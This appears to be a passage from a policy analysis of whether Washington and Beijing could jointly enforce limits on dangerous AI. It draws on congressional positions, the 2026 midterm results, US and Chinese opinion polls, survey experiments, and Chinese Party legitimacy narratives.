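Trump set his party's public line on AI risk on 14 September, when he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity "is a HOAX" (AP, *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers*, 2026). He also presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). Calling the danger a hoax undercuts the case for joint enforcement more directly than hostility to China does, because he will struggle to explain to voters why American agencies should share secrets with Beijing to prevent something he says is invented.

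More than a dozen Republicans broke with Trump and told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America". Thom Tillis of North Carolina said the danger was real, John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about machines that "no longer work for us", and Representatives Ralph Norman and Jeff Van Drew also disagreed with the president on the record. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended him, saying Trump meant only that people would not all be dead in ten years. *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight* (Gold, 2026) reports that Todd Young of Indiana asked Rubio for formal discussions between the National Security Council and AI developers.

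Others thought the warnings were self-serving. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, saw "rent-seeking" by big companies that wanted government to protect them from competitors, according to Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Rick Scott of Florida said the same of firms that ask for regulation. Ted Budd of North Carolina saw no need to slow down "because China's not slowing down", though he wanted companies to focus on making their systems safe.

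Republicans who accept that AI is dangerous will not necessarily support a partnership with China. Josh Hawley of Missouri fears the technology, which has led him to want both controls at home and separation from China. He has a bill with the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI, and he also wrote the 2025 bill that would have cut American AI off from China altogether.

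Republicans who focus on China talk mostly about markets and dependence. In July Tom Cotton of Arkansas wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that American companies relied too much on Chinese models, citing an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American start-ups build on them. IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that he wanted strict export controls, a ban on government contractors using more Chinese models, and an American "open AI ecosystem" to compete with China's models. On 20 November, hours after Trump returned from Shenzhen, two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, asked him to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing and government customers. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* contrasted their warnings about Chinese technology with Trump's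 warm tone in Shenzhen.

This campaign could unintentionally frustrate joint enforcement. If Washington and Beijing each sponsor stronger open-weight models to win foreign customers, more third parties will have capable models, and denying them chips will achieve less. Cotton and the two chairmen were responding to a real commercial problem, since the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese in October. But a partnership against third parties would require both governments to restrict the products these Republicans want to promote.

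### Opposing sales, opposing talks, opposing shared enforcement

In May, after Bessent announced the planned talks, Semafor asked three senators about them. Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the talks but wanted details. Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported them, saying the two countries would face similar threats. Blumenthal doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected the talks to lead to theft of intellectual property. The division did not follow party lines, and Kim and Lankford both hold firm views against Beijing on other matters. Lankford later signed the letter on religious prisoners, and Kim co-sponsored the bill on chipmaking machines.

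Commentators tend to merge three objections that such exchanges help to separate. The table compares the evidence for each.

| Objection | Evidence in Congress | Likely effect on joint enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| To selling China advanced chips | Near-unanimous votes on the chip bills, with leaders of both parties in favour | Removes the main thing Washington could offer in return |
| To talking with China about AI | A few wary statements; older limits on NASA and on military contacts | Makes talks harder to defend, but has not stopped them |
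| To sharing intelligence or force with China against others | No vote or bill aimed at it | Unknown; could block the costliest acts |

Opposition to chip sales is very well documented. Opposition to AI talks is real but scattered, and in 2026 more members of Congress signed letters asking for talks than spoke against them. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, called after the midterms for a "permanent, serious" dialogue, arguing that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its systems either (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*).

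Congress has not been asked about joint US–China action against third parties, because no president has proposed it, so its opposition is inferred from members' resistance to chip sales. That inference may not hold for members who resist the sales because they want America to stay ahead. They might accept a joint effort to keep a third country from catching up, since that also protects the lead. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June, the chairman, Tim Scott, said the United States could not let China "or any other adversary" gain an edge, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*. Someone who reasons this way could support a deal with China against the other adversaries.

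If the reason is distrust, the inference is much stronger. Blumenthal's worry about stolen technology would apply even more to a channel that carried satellite images and the names of suspect companies. A member who thinks Beijing breaks its promises, as Wyden said it did on trade, would hardly want to depend on it during a covert operation. Most members probably have both reasons, and chip votes can't show how much each one matters.

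The silence could also mean that the opposition is weaker than people suppose. Members of Congress have strong incentives to oppose what Beijing wants, but Beijing has not asked for joint enforcement. A request to help stop a terrorist group with a stolen model would come to Congress as a counter-terrorism measure involving China. The 29 House Democrats who asked for action on proliferation evidently did not think the idea was toxic, though they wrote only in general terms. Congress would most likely accept shared warnings, grow more doubtful as secrets became involved, and be broadly hostile to a joint strike. Only the prediction about secrets has any direct evidence behind it, and that evidence comes from old limits on military contacts.

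### Companies that lobby

Chip companies are the best-organised opponents of the hard line. On 3 September the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote with other groups to congressional leaders against Cotton's chip-tracking bill. According to Roll Call, they said that even the impression of deeper government control over American technology would do harm. Anthropic was the notable exception among the big AI companies. The Chinese government had objected to similar legislation earlier in the year, though for different reasons.

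The September letter also suggests that these firms would be unreliable allies of a deal, because joint enforcement would need the chip tracking that they lobbied against. If customers dislike a chip that reports its location to Washington, they would dislike it more if it also reported to Beijing. Current sales to China are also small. H200 sales there made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so the firm's interest lies in the sales that a future president might allow.

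The AI industry's spending did not win it a friendly Congress in 2026. Elon Musk and pro-AI political committees spent nearly half a billion dollars during the campaign and got almost nothing in return, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton. Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, expects the companies to recover. In *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can’t Repeat Congress’s Tech Governance Failures* (2026), she argues that both parties have long yielded to the industry's money and its warnings about the economy and national security. The national security warning is a problem for a partnership, because companies that resist regulation often say that it would help China win.

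### The November elections and the new committee leaders

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Associated Press results reported by Franzen (2026) in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*. The next morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. Even at those totals, they would need four Republican senators to end debate on an ordinary bill. Trump also keeps his veto over any AI law, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, and Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to override it.

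The election result gives little indication of voters' views on China. Hashim judged that AI decided few votes outside certain local races, although voters in dozens of places approved limits on data centres. Newton thought that high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption hurt Republicans most. The new majority's AI agenda is mainly domestic, with hearings, subpoenas and rules for the leading laboratories. Hashim predicted that a bill regulating the most advanced models would pass early in 2027 and that Trump might sign it. Such a law could help joint enforcement indirectly, since a government that inspects American laboratories has staff and methods to share. But it could also lead Congress to think it had dealt with the problem.

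The change of chairs matters more directly. Chairs choose which bills a committee considers, and Bracy (2026), in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, stresses the subpoena power that Democrats will gain. Parties usually, though not always, promote their most senior member on each committee. If Democrats do so in January, the committees most concerned with AI and China will have these leaders:

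| Committee | Democrat in line to lead | Why it matters | Record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House Foreign Affairs | Gregory Meeks | Diplomacy and export controls | Led the letter mentioning third parties |
| House select committee on China | Ro Khanna | Hearings, but no power to send bills to the floor | Wants an agreement on inspections |
| Senate Banking | Elizabeth Warren | Export controls and sanctions | Signed the letter for a formal agreement; wants tighter chip rules |
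| Senate Commerce | Maria Cantwell | AI testing and standards | Signed the same letter |
| Senate Finance | Ron Wyden | Trade and tariffs | Accused Trump of conceding too much to Xi |

At Senate Commerce, Cantwell, who joined the request for a mutual pause, would replace Cruz, who dismissed the warnings, as chair. Khanna would replace Moolenaar, who fought the science agreement, as chair of the House select committee if the House renews it, which it has to do in each new Congress. A president who wanted to extend the SI Dialogue would therefore find friendlier chairs in 2027 than in 2026, but offering chips in exchange would mean dealing with Warren, who would chair the committee that oversees them.

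The September letters are a poor guide to the Appropriations and Intelligence committees, which control spending and hear about covert operations and so matter more for the harder acts of enforcement. Democrats, then in the minority, also risked little by asking a Republican president to negotiate, since it let them criticise his inaction. They may be less willing to share the blame for an agreement that he signs. Tillis, a sympathetic Republican, is leaving the Senate, and the Democrat Roy Cooper won his seat, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026).

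Support for chip controls grew after the vote. A week later, senior members of both parties pressed for tighter limits, citing the allegations about Huang as a new argument, IANS reported in *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026).

### The 2028 presidential race

The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so a new president will take office on 20 January 2029. An arrangement that Trump and Xi made in early 2027 would have about two years before Trump's successor decided whether to keep it, and candidates would be campaigning for much of that time. In 2020 each side accused the other of weakness towards China. Trump's supporters spoke of "Beijing Biden", while Biden ran an advertisement claiming that Trump had rolled over for the Chinese. Candidates could easily attack an arrangement to share secrets with Beijing in the same way.

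A Democratic successor would inherit a deal that parts of the party had asked for. Meeks, Khanna and Van Hollen could defend it in Congress, and a new president might keep an incident channel if only because closing it would look reckless. But a Democrat would be more open than Trump to the charge of being soft on China, and Schultz's argument about doves suggests they would feel pressure to prove their toughness, most obviously on chips.

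Republicans could go either way on the talks after Trump. His friendliness towards Xi has kept many of them quiet, but once he has gone they may speak as Cotton and Moolenaar do. A Republican who wins by promising continuity might keep the talks, while one who wins as the tougher candidate would have promised to end them. The safest time to ask Congress to protect any part of a partnership by law is the year or so before the primaries begin in early 2028, when Democratic chairs who favour talks would be working with a Republican president who can deflect the charge of weakness.

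## Surveys and experiments on public opinion in both countries

No published survey in either country appears to ask about joint AI enforcement, so the evidence comes from related questions, some of them fairly close. Whether attacking an arrangement with Beijing helps a candidate in 2028 will depend on what American voters think of China. Their views have been softening for three years, while Congress has been trying to tighten the chip rules. China's Party leaders don't face competitive elections, but they still watch public opinion, and scholars have run experiments there on whether the public would turn on a leader who gave way to a rival.

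### What Americans think of China

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, has the most detailed recent figures. *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) reports two of its surveys. In March 2026, Pew asked 3,507 adults for their opinion of China. In January, it had asked 8,512 adults whether China was a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States, and 60 percent chose competitor.

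| Group | Favourable view of China, March 2026 | Call China an enemy, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 27% | 28% |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 18% | 44% |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 34% | 14% |
| Under 50 | 34% | 20% |
| 50 and over | 19% | 38% |

Only 14 percent of Americans viewed China favourably in 2023. Most of the past year's increase in that share came from Democrats. Age matters much more among Republicans, where 55 percent of those aged 50 and over call China an enemy, against 32 percent of younger ones. Older people vote in primaries at higher rates, so a Republican candidate will probably hear disproportionately from the hostile group.

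Gallup has also found warmer views of China in its February polls on other countries, which normally survey about 1,000 adults. The 2026 poll ran from 2 to 16 February, according to Gallup's *Americans' Views of Canada, Great Britain Drop to New Lows*. China's favourable rating rose 19 points between 2023 and 2026, according to Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that argues for a less military foreign policy. The 2023 figure was a record low of 15 percent, so about a third of Americans now view China favourably. Gallup also asks people to name the United States' greatest enemy. In February 2024, 67 percent of Republicans, 40 percent of independents and 18 percent of Democrats named China. China and Russia still top the list, but fewer people name either, and more name Iran or the United States itself.

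The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, whose yearly survey usually covers about 2,000 adults, asks what the government should do about China. Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, reports that in July 2026, 57 percent wanted "friendly cooperation and engagement" and 40 percent wanted to limit the growth of China's power. Among Republicans, 63 percent of those who support Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement chose limits, while 57 percent of the others chose cooperation. MAGA supporters are 61 percent of Republicans, so at most about 45 percent of all Republicans favour cooperation. Trump had been praising Xi for months by then, but his strongest supporters had not followed him, which suggests that even a popular president may not be able to bring his party along on China.

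These views can change fast. Among Generation Z, support for cooperation rose from 38 to 59 percent between 2024 and 2025, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China*. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans calling China an enemy fell from 35 percent in January 2022 to 25 percent that spring, just after Russia invaded Ukraine. A year later, after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States, it was 38 percent. A president who relied on public support in 2026 to build a partnership could lose that support after one incident.

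### What they say about cooperating

Americans' support for cooperation with China depends on the alternative a pollster offers. In May 2026 American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants the US to rely less on Chinese trade, asked about the upcoming Beijing summit. By 66 percent to 12, respondents preferred that Trump "try to get a deal that will increase economic cooperation" over a hard line that would "further separate our two economies". The 39 percent whom American Compass classed as "China Hawks", who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment and chip exports to China, also preferred a deal, by 55 percent to 24. So many voters, like Senate Democrats, want talks with Beijing but oppose chip exports to China.

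The answers are very different when the subject is AI. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026), a poll of 1,068 adult citizens on 18–22 May, asked whether American companies should "share artificial intelligence research with Chinese companies". Ten percent said they should, 53 percent said they should not and 36 percent were not sure. For medical research, 39 percent said yes. Some of the gap must reflect a feeling that AI, unlike medicine, is a contest. But the question mentions neither anything received in return nor any danger that sharing might reduce. Voters might well see sharing an alert about a terrorist group's server differently. Still, the ten percent figure suggests how little support the partnership could have if opponents described it as giving AI research to China.

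In the same poll, 35 percent wanted a closer relationship with China and 15 percent a more distant one, down from 33 percent three years earlier, YouGov noted. Vaguer questions get more favorable answers. The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) reported that the Committee of 100, a group of prominent Chinese Americans, found fairly broad support in June 2025 for more cooperation on "diplomatic issues and policies that affect both countries". Few people would object to cooperation described so broadly, so the result is weak evidence of how they view inspectors or intelligence.

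The closest thing to a poll on an enforced AI agreement comes from the University of Maryland. Its researchers asked people to read and judge arguments on both sides, including the argument that a country which gave up lethal autonomous weapons could give an advantage to enemies that kept them. Afterward, 74 percent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning the development of such weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81 percent in 2024. Support was similar among Republicans (75 percent) and Democrats (77 percent).

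That result is encouraging for joint enforcement, but I have two reservations. The agency would be international, so respondents did not have to picture Chinese officers working beside American ones. They also had time to think without anyone campaigning against the treaty, and a senator facing re-election cannot count on voters having the same conditions.

| Pollster | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
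| American Compass | Economic deal with China, or a hard line | 66% to 12% |
| Chicago Council | Cooperation with China, or limits on its power | 57% to 40% |
| YouGov | Closer relationship, or more distant | 35% to 15% |
| YouGov | US companies should share medical research with Chinese ones | 39% yes |
| YouGov | US companies should share AI research with Chinese ones | 10% yes, 53% no |
| University of Maryland | Treaty and enforcement agency against autonomous weapons | 74% in favour |

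Chinese purchases of American farm products are one way to win votes for an AI deal. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*, which draws on surveys from March and May 2026, reports that majorities of Americans would accept lower tariffs on Chinese goods in return for larger purchases.

Democrats and Republicans differ on the purpose of cooperation with China. Brookings, a Washington think tank, and the Chicago Council ran another survey from 25 September to 5 October 2026, just after Xi's visit to Washington. *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (Mercer, 2026) reports that a majority of Democrats considered cooperation on shared challenges, such as climate change and arms control, a very important goal. Republicans wanted the United States to stay stronger than China and disliked the prospect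 of China becoming equally powerful. Both parties considered avoiding war very important. A Republican defending joint enforcement would have more success presenting it as a way to prevent a crisis than as a partnership of equals.

### Fear of AI against fear of losing to China

Many Americans see AI as a serious threat, perhaps more serious than some threats from China. In the Chicago Council's July survey, 51 percent called AI a critical threat to the country's vital interests over the next ten years, while 41 percent said the same of China's territorial ambitions (El Baz and Bach 2026, *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*). However, 40 percent said they did not know enough to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, so many of these opinions are probably not firmly held.

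The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* found in late September that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. This split matters for how much enforcement the public would want, because a pact against terrorists and criminals addresses the more common worry, while MIRI's plan to stop everyone from building superintelligence addresses the less common one.

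Pollsters have repeatedly set safety against the race with China, with uneven results:

- A Fox News poll in December 2025 offered voters a careful approach to AI or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose care, as Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported.
- In April 2026 a majority of voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.
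- A Politico poll that September found 63 percent who saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity. The same people were split on whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind, Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, noted. Trump's voters were especially likely to put the lead first.

The Fox question is the easiest to answer cautiously, because it does not require respondents to accept second place. The Politico question includes that tradeoff, and support for caution drops. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that mentioning the threat of Chinese leadership in AI reduced support for restrictions, though only a minority favored rapid development even then. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 37 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI ten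 out of ten.

In all these questions, only the United States would slow down. An agreement with China would also bind the rival that people fear losing to, so support for caution would plausibly rise among voters who mainly want to avoid falling behind. Voters who want to be ahead, as many Republicans told Brookings they do, may see the same agreement as a concession. Joint enforcement might suit these voters better than a mutual pause, since it would hold back other countries without necessarily holding back the United States.

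### Experiments on who can sell a deal

A survey experiment can show whether voters would react differently to the same deal from a different president, which a poll cannot. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of one story and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups must come from what they read.

Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks used this method in 2019 to test the old saying that only Nixon could go to China. Their American respondents read about a future president, described as either a hawk or a dove, in a dispute with China over the Arctic. The president then either held firm or made a conciliatory move. The useful comparison is between the effect of conciliation on a hawk's approval and on a dove's, because one type of president might be more popular whatever they did.

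Hawks did better than doves, and the experiment supported both of the explanations that theorists had offered. Respondents had more confidence in reconciliation when a hawk proposed it, and they were more likely to regard a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. Hawks also kept their advantage when the policy failed. That may be the most useful finding for joint enforcement, since some operations against foreign projects will go wrong, and a dove would then have less public support than a hawk.

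In a 2018 article on arms control, Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argue that dovish presidents face a "ratification premium", meaning they must concede more than hawks to get a treaty approved. Voters who doubt a dove's judgement look to hawkish senators for reassurance, so those senators can demand something in return for their support, typically more military spending. The standard example is Obama's bargain with the Senate over New START. Hawkish presidents need this endorsement less. The article's survey evidence supports the view that doves gain from such backing.

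Trump should benefit from the hawk's advantage with the voters most likely to object. Silver and Clancy report that 78 percent of Republicans aged 50 and over trust him to make good decisions about China, but only 11 percent of Democrats do. The experiments describe a president by reputation and mostly leave out how voters feel about a real one. Democrats like cooperation but dislike Trump, and it is unclear which would matter more to them if he signed a deal. The Democrats' letters in September suggest that at least their legislators would put the policy first.

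A dovish Democratic successor would have a harder time, and the concessions needed to win over hawks might be especially damaging in this case. To win Senate votes for New START, Obama put money into American missiles and laboratories, which Moscow could accept. In an AI deal, the obvious way to reassure hawks is to tighten chip controls, so each concession that won a senator could make the deal worse for Xi. A Democratic president might do better to offer hawks something else, such as more money for the Pentagon's own AI work, which would also annoy Beijing but would not take anything away from it.

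Neither experiment involved shared intelligence or an attack on a third country, and respondents did not see months of hostile advertising between reading the story and giving their opinion. The hawk's advantage is well supported as a tendency, but it is a poor basis for predicting how many votes a particular president could win for a particular agreement.

### How hawkish the Chinese public is

Most measures of nationalism among Beijing residents stopped rising or fell after about 2009, according to a 2017 study by Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard. Johnston was testing foreign commentators' frequent claim that rising popular nationalism is pushing the Chinese government towards a harder line. He used the Beijing Area Study, in which Peking University interviewed random samples of the city's residents in most years from 1998 to 2015. Its questions included whether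 people would rather be citizens of China than of any other country, and whether they would support their country even when it was wrong. Young people were less nationalistic than their elders, contrary to the usual picture.

Jessica Chen Weiss found in 2019, from several surveys, that most Chinese respondents wanted their country to rely more on military strength and spend more on defence, and that most approved of sending troops to take back disputed islands. Younger people might identify less strongly with the nation, but they were more hawkish on foreign policy, as were internet users and members of the elite.

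The two studies can be reconciled because Johnston measured pride and loyalty over time, while Weiss measured what people wanted the government to do. A person can be only mildly patriotic and still want the islands back. Johnston's evidence covers one city and ends in 2015, before the trade war and the American chip controls. It gives good reason to doubt that nationalism must always rise, but it does not describe China in 2026.

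Neither study shows much about how the public would view enforcement against a data centre in a third country. The hawkish answers about nearby islands concern land that Chinese schoolbooks describe as stolen, so they may not apply there. A public that wants China to use its power might welcome action abroad, or might resent acting alongside the Americans. *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports a joint survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center. It found that 90 percent of Chinese respondents, interviewed from April to June 2025, wanted their country to play an active part in world affairs, compared with 60 percent of Americans. Chinese respondents who want an active role might support policing dangerous AI projects, or might want China to lead the countries that object to great powers policing anyone.

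### How a Chinese leader could justify restraint

In 2018, Quek and Johnston asked whether a Chinese leader could back down in a crisis without losing public support. In their experiment, participants in China read about a confrontation over the islands that Japan controls as the Senkakus and China claims as the Diaoyu. The government in the story chose not to use force, and different groups read different reasons for that choice. Public disapproval shrank when, for example, the government appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation or accepted mediation by the United Nations.

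The UN result suggests a domestic reason for the Foreign Ministry to insist on a central UN role in AI, since UN involvement makes concessions easier to defend at home. Xi might likewise find it easier to explain a joint operation with some form of UN approval than one arranged privately with Washington. But the experiment was about backing down from a fight, and intervening in another country could require different justifications.

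Weiss and Allan Dafoe published two further experiments in 2019, one with an invented crisis and one that reminded respondents of recent events in China's territorial disputes. They found four things:

- After an explicit threat to use force, people disapproved more if the government then did nothing. This looks like an audience cost, and in a country without competitive elections.
- Vague tough talk raised approval even when no action followed.
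- Promising that China would succeed in the future made restraint now more acceptable.
- Reminders of the injustices that foreign powers had inflicted on China also raised approval.

The first result implies that Beijing could make it harder for itself to back down by publicly threatening a named AI project. The second gives it the easier option of criticising Washington loudly while cooperating in private. That might work in China, but members of Congress read Chinese statements too. An American president would have to defend a partner that was publicly insulting the United States, and might not be able to explain why. The last of the four is poorly suited to building support for a partnership, because the United States is one of the powers blamed in the story of injustice.

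Weiss and Dafoe measured public approval, but in Weeks's theory of autocracies, senior officials punish the leader. A Chinese leader could therefore suffer an audience cost among the public and remain secure in office.

### Chinese views of the United States and of AI

Chinese opinion of the United States is low but, like American opinion of China, has improved. Surveys by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy found warmer feelings towards the United States in 2025 than in 2024. According to *Threat and Opportunity*, an analysis of Chinese survey answers, people saw trade, global security and technological innovation as the areas where America threatened China most and also where the two countries had the most interests in common. Cultural exchange and education, which diplomats tend to regard as safe, ranked lower.

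That pattern suggests that the Chinese public would not find it strange for officials to discuss dangerous technology with Americans. But support for talking to a threatening power doesn't prove trust. In the same survey, a plurality were willing to restrict Americans in China in response to American restrictions on Chinese people. New chip controls or visa bans could easily turn opinion against a partnership unrelated to either.

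In a 2024 Ipsos survey of 32 countries, 83 percent of respondents in China and 39 percent in the United States agreed that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are more urban, educated and prosperous than the population as a whole, but the gap is still large. An American president could make the case for enforcement to a public that already fears AI, while Xi would have to explain to a hopeful one why China should help its main rival stop a dangerous project. Optimism about AI products need not extend to a foreign army's AI laboratory, but it may also mean that fewer Chinese people would press their government to act in the first place.

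### How far to trust the answers

Chinese survey respondents have reasons to be careful about their answers. In a 2024 article, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used a list experiment to measure this caution. Half the respondents see a list of harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same list plus one sensitive statement. To take invented numbers, if the first group agrees with 1.8 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 60 percent agree with the sensitive one, and no individual has revealed an opinion on it. When asked directly, more than 90 percent of respondents supported the Party. The list method put support at between 50 and 70 percent, and the researchers thought even that might be too high.

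Foreign policy is probably a less dangerous subject for Chinese respondents than the Party's right to rule. Hawkish opinions are usually safe to express in China, but friendly opinions of the United States are riskier when the press is hostile, so surveys taken in a tense year probably understate support for cooperation. Surveys taken in a year of friendly summits could overstate it, because respondents may simply repeat the news. Experiments are less affected, because caution that is equal across groups cancels out when researchers compare them. The comparison is still biased if one version of the story makes criticism feel riskier than another.

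Many recent Chinese studies recruit people online. Weiss found internet users somewhat more hawkish than others, so these samples may understate the public's willingness to compromise. The Beijing Area Study avoided that problem by interviewing people in person, but it covered only Beijing. American polls have similar but smaller sampling problems. YouGov draws on volunteers and weights them to match the population, while Pew recruits its panel from random samples of addresses, and this difference alone can put their results a few points apart.

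The use of hypothetical scenarios weakens the research in both countries. People reading about an imaginary Arctic dispute have no relatives serving there and no commentators trying to shape their opinion. Their answers are better evidence of how the public would first react to a deal than of how it would react six months later.

The missing survey would not be hard to run. Researchers could describe a dangerous AI project and vary whether a terrorist group, a Pakistani laboratory or a British company runs it. They could also vary how the governments respond, from a warning to a bombing raid, and whether the United States acts with China or with an ally. Comparing reactions to the same operation with each partner would show how much of the opposition is to working with China and how much is to the operation itself. At present, claims that the American public would or would not accept joint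 enforcement are guesses based on polls about trade and chips.

### How much opinion binds either government

Voters rarely choose a president or a senator for their foreign policy, and opinion on AI was only loosely linked to votes in 2026. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI. Two weeks earlier, voters had trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), although Trump was calling the danger a hoax. Republicans then lost both chambers for other reasons. Trump clearly did not feel obliged to share the public's fear of AI.

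Legislators may respond to opinion more than election results would suggest, because they try to anticipate trouble with voters. Michael Tomz, Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo gave members of the Israeli parliament a hypothetical choice about using military force and varied the level of public support they described. Members were considerably more willing to use force when told the public favoured it. If American legislators behave similarly, the polls on cooperation should reassure them about talks. Those polls have had little effect on the chip votes, probably because, as American Compass found, voters who want better relations with China also oppose selling it the best chips.

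Public opinion would weigh more on an American president if the partnership became visible and harmful. The death of American personnel in a joint operation would have this effect, as would a leak showing that Washington had given Beijing secrets about a friendly country. Republican primaries would add to the pressure. An AI disaster traced to a third country could instead increase support for the partnership, because people who had never thought about the matter might ask why the two strongest governments had not stopped it.

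Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out, so their opinions matter mainly when they protest or when a rival within the Party can use public anger to justify acting against the leader. Ordinary disapproval therefore poses little risk to Xi, who can also change what people hear about a deal. The risk would grow if information escaped his control, such as videos of an American strike on a country that Chinese people regard as a friend, or evidence that Beijing had known about the strike beforehand. Student protests against Japan in 2005 and 2012 spread quickly to many cities before the authorities stopped them. Such an episode would be more dangerous for a successor who had not yet secured his position than for Xi.

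Private warnings about a third-party project are unlikely to meet much public opposition in either country, because few people would know of them and most Americans, at least, favor talks. Joint force is most likely to provoke a strong reaction, but the public would react only after the two governments had used it. Public opinion is therefore more likely to reverse a partnership after an operation comes to light than to stop leaders from beginning one.

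## Party documents and conduct: nationalism, legitimacy and control in China

Xi can survive ordinary public disapproval. But the Party has spent decades telling Chinese people why it deserves to rule, and some of those reasons are hard to reconcile with helping the United States police other countries. The leadership's conduct is a better guide to what it will give up than its speeches and plans, which show what it wants people to believe.

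### What the Party says its rule rests on

Official Chinese history calls the years from the start of the First Opium War (1839) to the founding of the People's Republic (1949) the "century of humiliation". Britain took Hong Kong, foreign residents answered to their own courts, foreigners ran the customs service, and Japan eventually occupied much of the country. The Party's claim to deserve its rule starts from having ended this. At the Party's centenary in 2021, Xi declared that the "era of China being bullied is gone forever", according to AFP's *Xi hails 'irreversible' rise of China at 100th birthday of Communist Party*. He gave the same account on 1 July 2026 in *Speech at the Ceremony Marking the 105th Anniversary* (Xi 2026), describing a China "beset by internal turmoil and external aggression" until the Party gave the nation "a most reliable backbone".

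The Communist Party also bases its claim to rule on its record. EUCLERA's English version of the current five-year plan, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, refers to "the miracles of rapid economic growth and long-term social stability". The plan also acknowledges that demand is sluggish, that jobs and incomes are under pressure, and that property and local government debt remain dangerous. Some foreign scholars infer that the party must rely more on national pride as growth slows. The American political scientist Thomas Christensen argued similarly in 1996 that a party no longer communist had to be "even more Chinese". The plan still makes economic development the central task.

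The drafters also warn that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats". In Chinese official usage, hegemony means one country, usually the United States, dominating others.

### Where joint enforcement would collide with these claims

In 1900 an alliance of eight powers, including the United States and Japan, marched on Beijing to put down the Boxers, an anti-foreign movement that had besieged their diplomats. The victors made China agree to pay 450 million taels of silver, roughly 540 million ounces. A joint US–China attack on another country's data centre would be roughly the same kind of act, because the eight powers had also intervened together in a weaker country to remove what they saw as a common danger. A Chinese leader who joined such an attack would be in the invaders' position in the best-known story about why China needs the Party.

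The inspectors in MIRI's draft raise a related problem, because an American official who could veto a training run in Shenzhen would remind many Chinese people of the foreigners who once ran their country's customs service. Unlike the nineteenth-century treaties, which were one-sided, the agreement would give Chinese inspectors the same power over American companies, and Beijing could make that point at home.

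China's official AI papers oppose some of the milder acts too. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 holds that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. A US–China bloc that refused chips to states outside an agreement would be hard to describe as anything else. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Beijing routinely makes this complaint about American chip controls, and it would apply equally to controls that Beijing helped to run.

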